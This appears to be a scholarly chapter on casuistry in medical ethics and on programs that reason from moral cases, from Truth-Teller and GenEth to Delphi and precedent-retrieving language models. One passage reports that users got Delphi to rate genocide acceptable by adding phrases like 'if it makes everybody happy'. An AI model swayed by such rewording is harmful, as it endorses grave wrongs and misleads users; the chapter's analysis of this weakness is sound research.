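The invented welfare benefit had six written conditions, so researchers could check whether a network had learned them. Medical ethics has no agreed list of conditions, but people who disagree about moral theory still often give the same verdict on a case. *Casuistry* is a method of moral reasoning that builds on those verdicts. A casuist starts from a *paradigm case*, one whose verdict is clear, and judges harder cases by asking how their circumstances differ from those of the paradigm.

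Albert Jonsen, an ethicist who trained as a Jesuit, and the philosopher Stephen Toulmin revived the method in their book *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988). Tremblay (1999), in *The New Casuistry*, recommends it to lawyers, partly because they already reason from precedents and partly because it doesn't require them to choose between Kantianism and utilitarianism.

### An old method with a bad name

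Christianity has commandments that apply to everyone, and priests had to work out what these required in particular situations. This practice, called casuistry, was at its height between about 1550 and 1650, especially among Jesuits. The Philosophers' Magazine describes an Elizabethan case about whether innkeepers sin by serving drunken men. The answer was that an innkeeper who provides a house for evil pastimes sins mortally, because he is in effect inviting people to take part, but that an innkeeper may serve strong drink to drunks under certain conditions.

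In his *Provincial Letters* (1656–57), Blaise Pascal accused the Jesuits of using casuistry to excuse almost anything. Many casuists held that a person could act on an opinion if a respected authority had defended it, even if the opposite opinion had more support. With enough authorities to choose from, a confessor could usually find one who allowed what the penitent wanted to do. Large case bases have a similar weakness, as the telecom customers' data showed.

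Casuistry's bad reputation lasted. Tremblay quotes a 1945 encyclopedia that gives "quibbling, rationalization, sophistry" as one meaning of the word. Even after the revival, Tomlinson's *Casuistry in medical ethics* (1994) had the subtitle "Rehabilitated, or repeat offender?"

### Eleven commissioners

Jonsen and Toulmin became interested in casuistry while working for the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects of Biomedical and Behavioral Research, which the US Congress set up in 1974. Jonsen was one of its eleven members, and Toulmin was on the staff. Five members were scientists, and the others included lawyers and theologians. In *Equity and Principles*, Toulmin (1982) recalls that many people expected endless argument. One observer predicted that the Commission would settle "matters of eternal principle" by six votes to five.

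The members came close to agreement on almost everything, including details such as how to obtain consent for research on five-year-olds. According to Toulmin, they stayed close to agreement as long as they took one difficult class of cases at a time and compared it with clearer ones. But when they explained which principles justified their recommendations, the Catholics cited Catholic principles and the humanists cited humanist ones. In Toulmin's words, "they could not agree why they agreed about it." He concluded that they were surer of their verdicts than of the principles that supposedly supported them.

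One of the clear cases was the Tuskegee study, in which US government researchers observed Black men with syphilis for 40 years without treating them. The men had not consented, they received no benefit, and they came from a badly deprived minority. In a 2004 interview for the US health department, Jonsen calls the study "a constant echo" in the Commission's thinking. Toulmin says in his interview for the department that the study gave the members a "backstop" for comparing harder cases.

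Toulmin describes the Tuskegee researchers as injecting Black patients with cancerous substances. He seems to be confusing the study with one in which Chester Southam injected cancer cells into patients at a Brooklyn hospital. Both studies were unethical, so the mistake doesn't affect his verdict. But it would affect comparisons with new cases, because withholding treatment, as the Tuskegee researchers did, is a different wrong from injecting something dangerous.

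The Commission is encouraging but limited evidence for casuistry. The evidence comes mainly from two participants who later wrote a book defending the method, and there was no second commission that started from principles for comparison. The order of events is also less clear than their account suggests. Arras (2017), in *Methods in Bioethics*, repeats their claim that the Commission wrote the Belmont Report, its statement of principles, long after the members had reached consensus. But Jonsen says in his interview that the members held a four-day retreat on the principles about halfway through the Commission's life and then revised drafts for two years, so they were apparently working on principles and cases at the same time.

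Jonsen says the Commission also had no general answer for studies that expose children to more than minimal risk and don't benefit them, but might help to prevent a disease like polio. He says one would have to know how urgent the situation was and how likely the harms and benefits were.

### Agreement without a shared theory

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls agreements like the Commission's *incompletely theorized*, meaning that people accept a verdict or a modest rule without agreeing on the theory behind it. Sunstein's *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* opens with John Stuart Mill's observation that people agree more easily on "intermediate principles" than on first principles. Arras gives the example of a New York task force on surrogate parenting. Its members could hold different theories of what was wrong with surrogacy contracts and still agree that the contracts were a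 form of baby selling. Arras adds that the losing side may feel less aggrieved by a narrow decision than by one that rejects its deepest beliefs.

When commissioners agree on a case for different reasons, a value learner gets a reliable verdict but no single reason for it. Suppose some commissioners approve a study on children because the risk is small, and others because the parents have consented. The two groups will disagree about a risky study with parental consent, but a record of the first verdict alone would not show that.

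A developer could instead store each member's reason separately. The system can then extend the agreement to a new case if all the reasons support the same verdict, and ask about the case if they don't.

### Moving away from a paradigm

A casuist first describes the case in detail and lists the *maxims* that people typically cite in such situations. Maxims are short moral rules, such as "parents should normally make medical decisions for their children." The casuist then arranges similar cases by their distance from a paradigm and asks how the changed circumstances affect the force of each maxim.

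Arras's *Principles and Particularity* (1994) gives the example of a nursing-home director who wants to study why patients with Alzheimer's disease refuse to eat. The patients can't give informed consent. The paradigm case is the Nazi doctors' hypothermia experiments, which suggest that research without consent is always wrong.

| Circumstance | Hypothermia experiments | Nursing-home study |
|---|---|---|
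| Who | Enslaved prisoners | Patients with Alzheimer's disease |
| What | Lethal experiments | Observing and filming patients as they eat |
| Where | Death camps | A regulated home with a research review board |
| When | Between capture and execution | After the loss of capacity, with family consent and committee oversight |

Arras thinks the study might be so far from the paradigm that it is acceptable without the patients' consent. That seems right, but the two cases differ in all four circumstances, so comparing them doesn't show which differences matter. To find out, a casuist could vary one circumstance at a time, as Steging and colleagues did with the welfare benefit. For example, the casuist could suppose that the family refuses, or that the researchers also want to take blood.

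### A newborn in intensive care

Arras also works through a case about withdrawing life-sustaining treatment. Robert Johnson was born at 28 weeks, and ten months later he weighed 6.6 pounds. He had needed a ventilator for a severe lung disorder, had suffered strokes and seizures, and could not absorb enough food. The staff felt they were torturing him for no good reason. His parents hoped for a miracle and demanded that "everything be done."

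1. The casuist first describes the case. For use at the bedside, Jonsen developed a checklist with a physician and a lawyer, which University of Washington's *Summary of Methodology* compares to the routine medical students learn for examining a patient. It has four headings: medical indications, patient preferences, quality of life and contextual features. Robert is too young to have stated any preferences, so his parents' wishes become especially important.
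2. The casuist then lists the maxims. One is that parents should normally decide for their children. Another is that doctors need not offer medically futile treatment. Here they conflict.
3. Next, the casuist finds a paradigm for each side. In the first, well-informed, well-meaning parents make an ordinary medical decision. The second comes from the same intensive care unit, where a child had trisomy 18, a fatal chromosomal condition, and intestines outside the body. The parents wanted surgery because they believed it was God's will. The whole medical team agreed to refuse, since surgery would have caused prolonged pain with no compensating benefit.
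4. Finally, the casuist decides which paradigm Robert's case is closer to.

| | Ordinary parental decision | Robert Johnson | Child with trisomy 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prognosis | Treatment may help | "No hope," according to a resident | Fatal |
| Burden of treatment | Acceptable | Ventilator, frequent needles | Surgery, prolonged pain |
| Parents' position | Informed choice | Hope for a miracle | Surgery is God's will |
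| Verdict | Follow the parents' decision | Disputed | Refuse treatment |

The team judged Robert's case closer to the trisomy case because in both the treatment was futile and extremely burdensome. This supports overriding his parents' demand.

The lawyer for Robert's parents could point to several differences. Robert had a very poor prognosis but no fatal diagnosis, and he had already survived for ten months. The team in the earlier case declined to start a treatment, whereas here it would be stopping one. The lawyer could also dispute the word "futile", because parents who value any additional life would not consider a ventilator futile if it kept their son alive. Arras acknowledges that the cases differ but says the team found the similarities more important, a judgment that casuistry offers no formula for checking.

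Even a well-documented paradigm can support different conclusions. In 1976 the New Jersey Supreme Court held that doctors could withdraw the respirator from Karen Quinlan, who was in a persistent vegetative state. Nine years later it considered the case of Claire Conroy, who had severe dementia and received food through a nasal tube. *Quinlan* supports removing Conroy's tube if the decisive features were the bleak prognosis and the balance of benefits and burdens, but not if the respirator or the vegetative state was decisive.

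Arras says later readers came to emphasize different aspects of *Quinlan*. In the reason model, the first court fixes the reason for its decision. Casuistry lets later interpreters revise that reason, which makes a paradigm case more adaptable but less binding.

### Choosing the line of cases

Arras doubts that anyone can move from one case to the next without some theory of what makes cases similar. He discusses a proposal to take organs for transplant from anencephalic infants, who are born without most of the brain and soon die. Supporters compared these infants to brain-dead patients, from whom doctors already took organs. Opponents compared them to fetuses that cannot survive, because the National Commission had rejected research that would shorten their lives. Choosing between these comparisons requires a view about death and the infants' moral status, and the earlier cases don't supply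 one.

Casuists disagree about how serious this problem is. Those whom Arras calls "hard-core" think principles only summarize verdicts people have already reached. Moderate casuists let principles guide new verdicts, and Jonsen moved toward this view in his later work. The historical casuists were closer to the moderates, since they applied existing religious doctrine to cases. A reviewer of *The Abuse of Casuistry* in *Commonweal* questions why the book uses the name "casuistry" for a procedure in which cases come first and principles emerge afterwards.

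The ethicist Carson Strong offers a different reply, which is to compare a new case with two or more paradigms. Jonsen uses a single paradigm and a series of related cases, so the choice of paradigm can determine the verdict. For the anencephalic infants, Strong would consider both the brain-dead patients and the fetuses, and each side would have to explain why its comparison matters more.

This makes it harder to get the wanted verdict just by choosing a convenient starting point. But someone still has to choose the paradigms and judge which is closest to the case, a problem that lists of legal factors did not solve either.

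Strong's method may also differ less from principle-based approaches than it appears to. Defenders of principles often use specification, which makes a general principle more concrete by adding conditions and exceptions. *Specification and other methods for determining morally relevant facts* argues that Strong's casuistry is similar in structure and function, and that any account of applied ethics needs a method of this kind.

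### Shared prejudice

The people who choose the cases can also have a narrow view of what is at stake. Arras notes that health professionals largely set the agenda of bioethics, and that feminist critics blame this for the neglect of problems such as the unequal treatment of women in health care. Case descriptions often give the attending physician's view and leave out those of nurses and social workers.

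Robert Johnson's case shows how this can happen. The staff judged how close it was to the paradigms, one of which was their own unit's earlier decision. In the written description, the parents are "unsophisticated" and "denying the inevitable," but a parent might have described the same ten months very differently.

If a whole profession shares a prejudice, comparing cases may only make the prejudice more consistent. Southam had government funding and the support of the medical profession, and leading journalists ridiculed his critics. A case base of leading doctors' verdicts from that time might have included his research as an example of acceptable practice, and a value learner trained on it would then have had no basis for classifying the research as unacceptable.

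Arras replies that a society's precedents usually contain material for criticizing its current practices. When the US Supreme Court upheld a law against homosexual acts in *Bowers v. Hardwick* (1986), Justice Harry Blackmun dissented, citing earlier decisions on contraception, abortion and pornography in the home. The Court came to agree with him 17 years later. His dissent shows that reasoning from cases can support reform, but the cases alone did not lead the Court to it, since the majority had the same precedents in 1986 and still upheld the law. As Arras says, Blackmun also relied on a strong principle of individual liberty.

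Principles are no guarantee against prejudice either. Arras points out that for centuries philosophers endorsed equal respect while accepting the exclusion of women from public life.

Other critics, such as Beresford (1996) in *Can phronesis save the life of medical ethics?*, doubt that studying cases can bring consensus when people disagree about the goods at stake. Beresford argues that practical judgment requires attention to those goods as well as the details of the case. Arras accepts much of this but thinks casuistry can at least narrow a disagreement, as it has on some questions about care for dying patients.

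Reasoning from case to case can also miss the combined effect of many decisions. In *Compassion in Dying v. Washington* (1996), a federal appeals court extended precedents on contraception, abortion and the refusal of treatment to physician-assisted suicide. Critics feared that a right limited at first to competent patients in unbearable pain would gradually expand, and that depressed patients would die needlessly. The court declined to consider such consequences, saying it was deciding "only the issue before us."

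The Supreme Court reversed the decision in 1997. Whatever one thinks of the result, Arras seems right that a policy needs evidence about its effects as well as consistency with past cases. A value learner's answers need both too.

### Principles and cases correct each other

The main alternative to casuistry in bioethics comes from Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, who base their approach on four principles: respect for autonomy, doing good (beneficence), avoiding harm (nonmaleficence) and justice. An early edition of their textbook included a chart in which theories justify principles, principles justify rules, and rules justify judgments about cases. Casuists objected that confident judgments about cases should also be able to change the principles.

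Beauchamp and Childress came to agree, and they now use *reflective equilibrium*, John Rawls's term for adjusting principles and judgments until they fit together. Someone who judges the nursing-home study acceptable, for example, has to revise the principle "never do research without the subject's consent" to allow harmless observation with family consent and independent oversight. Many doctors judged Southam's research acceptable, but the principle that patients must be able to refuse gave others a reason to reject that judgment.

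Arras favors combining the two approaches, but he doubts that specification makes the result depend any less on judgment. Suppose a principle allows people to make their own reproductive choices, and somebody adds an exception for choices that would severely harm a future child. Deciding how severe the harm must be requires weighing the same competing considerations as before. But writing down the exception makes the judgment visible, so other people can test it on new cases.

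For a value learner, reflective equilibrium means that when the constitution and the case base conflict, a developer has to decide whether the principle is too broad or the verdict is wrong. The verdict on a clear paradigm case like Tuskegee should usually outweigh a newly drafted principle, but a single annotator's verdict on a borderline case should not.

### Common law without courts

The philosopher Norbert Paulo takes the comparison between casuistry and common law further than most casuists do. He argues that casuists should generally be faithful to their paradigms but may distinguish or overrule them, much as judges do with precedents. This answers part of the charge that casuistry is too conservative, because it lets casuists correct their paradigms. Paulo also uses legal reasoning by analogy as a model for casuistry, according to *The Confluence of Philosophy and Law in Applied Ethics*,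 a review of his book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews.

But when a high court overrules a precedent, lower courts must follow the new decision, and lawyers can look it up. As Arras notes, a pluralistic society has no moral experts with comparable authority, and rival commentators can always reinterpret a paradigm. If the staff of the intensive care unit changed their minds about the trisomy case, another hospital might never hear of it. Many of the best-known cases in bioethics, including *Quinlan* and *Conroy*, are court cases, probably because the courts published the facts, the verdicts and the reasons for everyone to discuss.

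Toulmin writes that for about the first 300 years of Roman history, priests called pontiffs settled disputes without having to cite rules or justify their decisions. He thinks this worked because Rome was a small community whose citizens shared ideas of fairness and trusted the pontiffs. As the city grew, it needed junior judges, whom citizens did not trust as much, and rules helped keep their decisions consistent.

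A developer who collects unexplained verdicts from thousands of annotators is using the Roman pontiffs' method in conditions more like those of the later city, because annotators may not share a moral tradition and users have no particular reason to trust them. A case base of moral judgments therefore needs substitutes for the public record of facts and reasons that courts provide, and for their authority to resolve conflicts and overrule mistakes. Choosing who holds that authority is itself a moral and political decision, as it is when researchers collect public judgments on cases for AI policy.

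The record should also show who agreed with each verdict and who was affected by it. Nearly everyone now condemns the Tuskegee study, so it can serve as a paradigm for many communities. One medical team supported the trisomy decision, despite the parents' objection. The case base could include that decision as the unit's precedent, along with the parents' reasons, but other hospitals should not have to treat it as a paradigm.

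## Computer programs for ethical cases

Casuists compare a hard case with clearer ones, much as HYPO compared trade secret cases. In the 1990s Ashley and Bruce McLaren, a doctoral student at Pittsburgh, tried to write a program to do the same in ethics. *Case-Based Comparative Evaluation in TRUTH-TELLER* (McLaren and Ashley, 1995) describes the result. Given two dilemmas about whether to tell the truth, Truth-Teller writes a short comparison of the reasons in each. A casuist who follows Carson Strong's method needs such comparisons to judge which paradigm a case is closest to, but Truth-Teller doesn't choose the paradigms or decide the case.

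### Comparing two dilemmas about honesty

In one of the program's cases, Victor, a young lawyer, must decide whether to tell a client that he has never done the kind of complex transaction the client needs. In another, Terry, a Little League coach, discovers halfway through the season that his star player is three months over age, and he must decide whether to ignore it.

People first translate each story into a formal description. It lists who might tell the truth, who would hear it, and who else it would affect. It also lists how these people are related, using about 80 kinds of relationship, and the possible actions with the reasons for each. Every reason falls under fairness, veracity, producing benefit or avoiding harm. The program also records whether a reason is selfish, whether an ethical principle supports it, and how serious the consequences are.

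Truth-Teller begins by matching reasons. Victor's client has a right to know about his inexperience, and Terry's opponents have a right to a game played by the rules. Both reasons fall under fairness, so they match. Terry's wish to set an example of honesty for children has no counterpart in Victor's case, so it counts as a distinction.

The program then rates the reasons. It rates the fairness reason as stronger for Victor than for Terry because clients place a lot of trust in their lawyers. Finally, the program selects the points worth mentioning and writes up the case for each man having the stronger grounds for honesty. Victor owes his client more, but Terry would set an example and has little to gain from silence.

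One reason is stronger than another if its consequences are more serious. Otherwise, it must be stronger on at least one of four qualities (trust, duty, altruism and principle) and weaker on none. Like HYPO's lattice, this test leaves many pairs unranked.

The ratings can also give odd results. Victor might tell the truth partly to earn his client's goodwill, and Truth-Teller counts this selfish motive against him when it compares him with Terry. Without that motive, Victor would have one less reason to be honest, but his case for honesty would look stronger. The program seems to use how admirable a motive is as a measure of how much it supports the action.

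Truth-Teller does better when it compares Victor with Josh, who meets a murderer looking for his ex-wife Judy. The murderer asks Josh where she lives. The program reports that a life is at stake in only one of the dilemmas, so they are difficult to compare. It then lists the reasons in each without producing an argument about whether Victor or Josh has the stronger grounds for telling the truth.

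Five ethicists, including Strong, graded the program's comparisons from 1 to 10, as if undergraduates had written them. The first batch also contained two comparisons by people, a graduate student in medical ethics and a law professor. The graders knew that people had written some of the comparisons, but not which ones.

| Comparisons | Reasonable | Complete | Sensitive to context |
|---|---|---|---|
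| Program, 20 random pairs | 6.3 | 6.2 | 6.1 |
| Program, Victor's case against five others | 6.7 | 6.9 | 7.0 |
| People, two pairs | 8.2 | 7.7 | 7.8 |

Two of the program's texts beat one of the human texts on all three measures. But there were only two human texts, and they covered different pairs of cases than the program's did, so the table gives only a rough idea of the gap between the program and the humans.

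Several graders complained that the program never generated "what if" questions, which HYPO could do. They also questioned some of its matches. One doubted that enhancing one's professional status and making money are similar just because both produce a benefit. The same difficulty arises with CATO's hierarchy, where two factors with a common parent are not always interchangeable.

### Principles defined by their cases

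Truth-Teller needs somebody to pick the second case. McLaren's next program, SIROCCO, searches for relevant cases and principles itself. It uses decisions by the ethics board of the National Society of Professional Engineers in the United States. The board publishes its reasoning and cites both the society's code and its own past cases.

The code requires engineers to put public safety first and to protect their clients' confidences, but its wording doesn't settle what to do when these conflict. The board's decisions give more guidance. In a 1989 case, a client told an engineer inspecting the structure of an apartment building, in confidence, that its electrical and mechanical systems violated safety codes. The engineer mentioned this in his confidential report but didn't alert the authorities. The board decided that he had acted unethically.

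McLaren (2003), in *Extensionally Defining Principles and Cases in Ethics*, argues that decisions like this define a principle *extensionally*, through the facts that experts have linked to it. It may be impossible to write a deductive definition of "public safety" that covers every case, but a program can store these links.

SIROCCO represents a case as a series of simple facts in a restricted vocabulary: who did what, to whom, and in what order. It also records which facts the board connected to each principle or earlier case. The search then goes roughly as follows:

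1. A quick comparison finds past cases with many of the same kinds of facts, ignoring how the facts fit together.
2. A slower one tries to match the people and events in the best candidates with those in the new case, concentrating on the facts that mattered to the board.
3. The program uses these matches to suggest principles and precedents.

Suppose a client tells an engineer in confidence that a bridge is unsafe. The bridge would correspond to the apartment building, and SIROCCO could suggest the 1989 decision and the principle about public safety, but the engineer would still decide what to do.

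McLaren compared SIROCCO with a version that didn't use the links. The full version was better at predicting which principles and cases were relevant, and it also outperformed a program that searched the full text of the decisions. Ashley (2004), in *Capturing the Dialectic between Principles and Cases*, takes this as evidence that principles and cases inform each other, as theorists of law and ethics had long supposed. That seems a fair description of how the board works, though the results don't show that the board's decisions are right.

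Translating the decisions by hand was slow, and language models can now do much of it. *A case-based methodology for computational support of professional ethics evaluation* (Rauch, 2026) presents ProEthica, which uses language models to turn published ethics opinions into structured cases, while people review the shared vocabulary. Searching these structured cases found more of the precedents that expert boards had cited than comparing sections of text by their embeddings (numerical summaries of meaning) did.

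### Learning a principle from four cases

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, wanted a program that could learn how to decide ethical cases, which Truth-Teller and SIROCCO don't do. They used W. D. Ross's theory of *prima facie* duties, which hold unless a stronger duty outweighs them. Ross gave no general procedure for deciding which duty is stronger, so the Andersons tried to learn one from ethicists' verdicts.

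MedEthEx, a program from the mid-2000s, deals with a single dilemma: whether a health care worker should accept or challenge a competent adult's refusal of recommended treatment. Each option gets three scores between −2 and +2, for respecting autonomy, avoiding harm and doing good. Challenging the patient scores −1 for autonomy. Accepting the refusal scores +2 for autonomy if the decision is fully autonomous and +1 if that is doubtful, perhaps because the patient has an irrational fear of medication.

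MedEthEx learned that the worker should challenge a decision that is not fully autonomous if accepting it would cause any harm or lose a great benefit. Four simplified cases are enough to derive this principle. Each number is the score for challenging minus the score for accepting.

| Why the patient refuses, and what follows | Autonomy | Avoiding harm | Doing good | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
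| Firm religious belief; death | −3 | +4 | +4 | Accept |
| Irrational fear; some harm | −2 | +2 | 0 | Challenge |
| Irrational fear; loss of a great benefit | −2 | 0 | +4 | Challenge |
| Irrational fear; loss of a small benefit | −2 | 0 | +2 | Accept |

The Andersons used *inductive logic programming*, which searches for a logical rule that covers all the positive examples and none of the negative ones. Here the positive examples are the two cases where the worker should challenge the patient.

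The search can start with the rule "always challenge", which wrongly covers the first and last cases. Requiring an autonomy difference of at least −2 excludes the religious patient. Requiring a harm difference of at least 1 then excludes the last case, but it also excludes the third, which the rule should cover. The program therefore keeps this as one clause and looks for a second clause to cover the third case. The result is:

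challenge if (autonomy ≥ −2 and harm ≥ 1) or (autonomy ≥ −2 and good ≥ 3)

Adding up the differences with a fixed weight for each duty could not reproduce these verdicts. In the second case, two points for avoiding harm outweigh two points for autonomy, so avoiding harm must have the larger weight. But then four points for avoiding harm would outweigh three for autonomy in the first case, and the worker would have to challenge the religious patient. The logical rule avoids this because it never allows a challenge to a fully autonomous decision, however great the harm.

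The Andersons also trained MedEthEx on four cases. Its scoring allows 18 combinations, and they reported that the principle it learned agreed with the consensus of ethicists on the other 14. As far as they knew, nobody had stated the principle before. *How Machines Can Advance Ethics* describes how trying to build ethical machines has improved the Andersons' own understanding of ethics, and MedEthEx looks like a good example. But the domain is very small, and people had already decided which duties were relevant and how to score them.

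### GenEth and its test

GenEth extends the method to other domains. *Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics* (Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit, 2024) describes how it works. Experts name the ethically relevant features of a domain and say which action is right in a set of dilemmas. Each action gets a score for each feature, usually from −2 to +2. GenEth then uses inductive logic programming to search for the most general principle that the experts' verdicts support.

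The method cannot deal with contradictions. If two cases have identical scores but opposite verdicts, no rule based on those scores can fit both, so an expert has to add a feature that separates the cases, refine a score or change a verdict. This takes work, but unlike a pooled reward model, it makes people look for the cause of the conflict.

To test GenEth's principles, the Andersons gave five ethicists 28 multiple-choice questions from several domains, including medical treatment and driving. The ethicists chose the same answer as the system 123 times out of 140, or 88%. They answered from ordinary descriptions of the dilemmas, so the result is some evidence for the scores as well as the principles. But it provides little evidence about messier situations where nobody has picked out the relevant features in advance.

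### Killing, letting die and changing one's mind

Particularists such as Jonathan Dancy doubt that moral judgment needs principles. They argue that a consideration can favor an action in one situation and count against it in another. Dancy suggested that neural networks might help explain how people could learn morality without principles. In 2006 the philosopher Marcello Guarini tried using neural networks this way. According to CogSci Summaries, his work belongs to the debate between principle-based and case-based approaches to moral reasoning.

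Guarini trained small networks on cases of killing or letting die, such as Jack killing Jill in self-defense or letting her die to make money, each labeled acceptable or unacceptable. The networks received a description of each act with its motive or consequences, but no rules. They classified many new cases plausibly, and Guarini concluded that some classification is possible without consulting explicit principles.

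He thought *reclassifying* a case was different. Suppose someone accepts killing in self-defense but condemns letting an attacker die in self-defense. Looking at either case alone gives no reason to change the verdict. Comparing them shows that they differ only in whether the person kills or lets die, and it would be strange if that made letting die the worse act. One of the verdicts probably has to change, unless the cases differ in some other way.

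Guarini called two cases that differ in one respect but receive opposite verdicts contrast cases. His classifying networks took one case at a time, so they could not compare two verdicts and detect a conflict between them. He argued that principles best explain how people revise their judgments, because judging whether a single difference can justify opposite verdicts means considering other cases with the same difference.

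The single-condition comparisons in the welfare benefit experiments can therefore lead annotators to reconsider their labels, as well as show what a classifier has learned. A dataset of unrelated examples contains few pairs that differ in only one condition, so its annotators would rarely have this opportunity.

### Estimating the weights of reasons

Alcaraz and colleagues use a model that allows for the particularists' point. Each reason counts for or against an action and has a weight. Other facts can strengthen or weaken a reason, and a fact that cancels a reason is called an *undercutter*. For each option, the model adds the weights of the reasons for it and subtracts the weights of the reasons against it. It permits whichever option has the highest total.

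In their example, someone has a piece of cake and a hungry niece. He promised his mother that he would eat the cake, and he would enjoy it. Each of these is a reason to eat it, with a weight of 2. The niece's hunger (3) and the pleasure she would get from the cake (2) are reasons to give it to her. She stole a toy earlier, which is a reason not to reward her (3). If she regrets the theft, the weight of that reason drops by 2. If his mother releases him from the promise, the promise no longer counts.

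| Mother releases him | Niece regrets the theft | Eat the cake | Give it away | Permitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 4 | 2 | Eat |
| Yes | No | 2 | 2 | Either |
| No | Yes | 4 | 4 | Either |
| Yes | Yes | 2 | 4 | Give |

An undercutter can also represent the barrier in MedEthEx. If the patient's decision were fully autonomous, its autonomy would cancel the reasons for challenging it, no matter how much harm was at stake.

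The weights here are assumed, but the method is meant to estimate them from verdicts, using a genetic algorithm. The program starts with ten lists of weights and scores each by how many training cases it gets right. It keeps the better lists, swaps parts between some of them, and makes random changes to introduce new values. It repeats this for up to 100 generations.

Alcaraz and colleagues tested the method on artificial cases. They generated a random network of considerations with known weights, used it to decide 500 cases with five options each, and then hid the weights. The algorithm trained on 200 of the cases and predicted the decisions in the other 300. With 50 considerations its accuracy was roughly 90%, and with 100 it was still well above 80%.

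Accuracy remained between 90% and 95% even when the researchers replaced the correct answers in 40% of the training cases with random ones. They suspected that much of this accuracy came from information about which considerations supported, weakened or canceled which others. To test this, they gave every consideration the same weight and did no training. This version scored between 62% and 73%, depending on the formula for combining weights.

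Training therefore added about 22 to 28 percentage points, and the structure provided the rest. But in a real application, people would have to supply the structure. Alcaraz and colleagues suggest asking experts, such as professional ethicists, to do this. They have not yet tested the method on real judgments.

Real errors may also do more damage than the random ones, which don't shift the weights in any consistent direction. If most annotators overlook the niece's regret, the algorithm will learn that regret hardly matters.

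The experiments measured the algorithm's verdicts, not whether it recovered the hidden weights. As with the hunting cases, different weights can fit the same verdicts, so a learned weight presented as an explanation may differ from the hidden one.

### Delphi and the judgments of crowds

All these programs need people to describe each case in a special format. Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington released in 2021, accepts ordinary sentences. Its developers trained a language model on about 1.7 million moral judgments, most of them from US crowdworkers. The judgments cover everyday situations and are mostly short verdicts, such as "it's rude" or "it's okay".

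Delphi could respond to details that nobody had listed as factors. It rated killing a bear as wrong, killing one to save a child as acceptable, and killing one to please a child as wrong. A program like GenEth could make these distinctions only after an expert had named the relevant features. Alcaraz and colleagues call Delphi's ability to generalize to new situations impressive.

But small changes of wording could also lead the model to wrong answers. Users of the 2021 demonstration found that adding a phrase like "if it makes everybody happy" could get it to rate terrible acts, even genocide, as acceptable. The model had presumably learned that good intentions often excuse an action, but not when they fail to. The people who labeled the training data would easily have recognized that limit, but they judged examples and never stated it.

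That version is now out of date, and current language models are far more capable. In a 2025 article in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, the developers describe Delphi more cautiously, as a system that predicts the moral judgments of US participants. They report that it generalized better than the off-the-shelf language models they compared it with, but had limited awareness of other cultures and reproduced common social biases. They also test a hybrid system inspired by John Rawls, in which explicit moral constraints help to correct judgments learned from examples. This resembles reflective equilibrium, except that the program adjusts only the judgments, not the principles.

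### Asking for a reason

Suppose each program had the data to handle the case of the manager who asks for an unconscious employee's diagnosis. The table shows what a nurse could learn by asking each program to explain its answer.

| Program | Explanation available | What the nurse would still have to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Truth-Teller | Reasons this case shares with the paramedic's, and differences between them | Which differences are decisive |
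| SIROCCO | Relevant principles and past decisions, with the facts that connect them | What to do when they conflict |
| GenEth | A general rule, and the judged cases behind it | Whether the scores for this case are right |
| Guarini's networks | None beyond the verdict | Which feature made the difference |
| Weights of reasons | The reasons on each side, with their weights and anything that canceled them | Why a reason has that weight |
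| Delphi | A short verdict | Why it is wrong or acceptable |

The explanations from GenEth and the weights-of-reasons method have an advantage over the precedents that Prakken and Ratsma attach to a classifier's outputs, because the rule or the weights produce the verdict. The nurse can change a score or remove a reason, see whether the answer changes, and correct the program if it shouldn't have.

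She gets this because a person has already made many of the moral judgments. Before GenEth can apply its rule, someone has to notice that the manager might use the diagnosis against the employee, treat that as a harm and decide how serious it is. Delphi requires none of this, and it might respond to the danger even if nobody had mentioned it. But the nurse could find out whether it had only by rewording her question and seeing if the verdict changed.

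## Language models that decide by precedent

Delphi learned from its examples during training, so nobody can look up which ones led to a particular verdict. A language model can also read past decisions when making a new one. The examples then stay outside the model, so users can see which ones it relied on, and developers can add or remove examples without retraining the model.

In *Case Law Grounding*, Chen and Zhang (2025) tested a simple version of this idea on content moderation and ratings of toxic posts. They asked whether past decisions guide people and a language model better than written rules do.

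### Retrieve, select, vote

Their method has three steps:

1. A program retrieves the 15 past cases whose text is most similar to that of the new case, as measured by their embeddings.
2. The decision-maker, who can be a person or a language model, reads each retrieved case with its outcome and marks it as a precedent or as not applicable.
3. The program gives the new case the most common outcome among the precedents. In a tie, the outcome of the closest precedent wins.

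Suppose someone advertises a chat server in a video game forum, and a moderator marks five of the 15 retrieved comments as precedents. If earlier moderators removed three of the five and kept two, the program removes the advertisement. If she marks none of them, the program follows the closest of the 15 even though she rejected it as a precedent, whereas HYPO would have had no case to cite.

When a language model (GPT-4 Turbo) did the marking, it considered one retrieved case at a time. Its instructions set a low bar for relevance, since a past decision counted if the new comment "exhibits some similarities to the past comment."

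### Gains over written guidelines

The moderation cases came from three Reddit forums: r/Games, r/Coronavirus and r/AmItheAsshole, where people describe a personal conflict and ask who was in the wrong. The correct answer was the forum moderators' actual decision to keep or remove the comment.

In the toxicity task, the correct answer was a particular group's average rating of a post on a scale from 1 to 5, rounded to a whole number. Members of both groups had seen toxic posts online, but only those in one group had been targets.

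Chen and Zhang recruited 35 people from the forums and 60 crowdworkers who matched the two toxicity groups. Some participants used the three-step method, and others read written guidelines before deciding. GPT-4 Turbo did the task both ways. The table shows how many percentage points more accurate the three-step method was.

| Group to match | Gain for people | Gain for the language model |
|---|---|---|
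| r/Games | 16.0 | 32.9 |
| r/Coronavirus | 23.3 | 23.9 |
| r/AmItheAsshole | 3.3 (not significant) | 10.6 (not significant) |
| Had seen toxic posts, never a target | 16.7 | 23.6 |
| Had seen toxic posts and been a target | 19.1 | 20.8 |

Chen and Zhang suspect that r/AmItheAsshole benefited less from precedents because its moderators tend to leave doubtful comments up. If moderators tolerate ambiguity, there may be less for precedents to clarify.

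The other gains are large, but some of them probably come from information the guidelines lacked. Past decisions show how strict a forum's moderators are in practice, which published rules may not. Both toxicity groups had the same guidelines, although people who have been targets tend to give higher ratings, so only the precedents could show a decision-maker which group to match. A fairer comparison would let somebody rewrite the guidelines after reading the same past decisions.

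Some of the samples were also very small. Each participant judged a batch of ten cases, and the human result for r/Coronavirus comes from a single batch. "Accurate" means agreeing with the moderators or raters, so a method that copies their past decisions is scored as correct even when it repeats their mistakes.

### Binding precedents and larger searches

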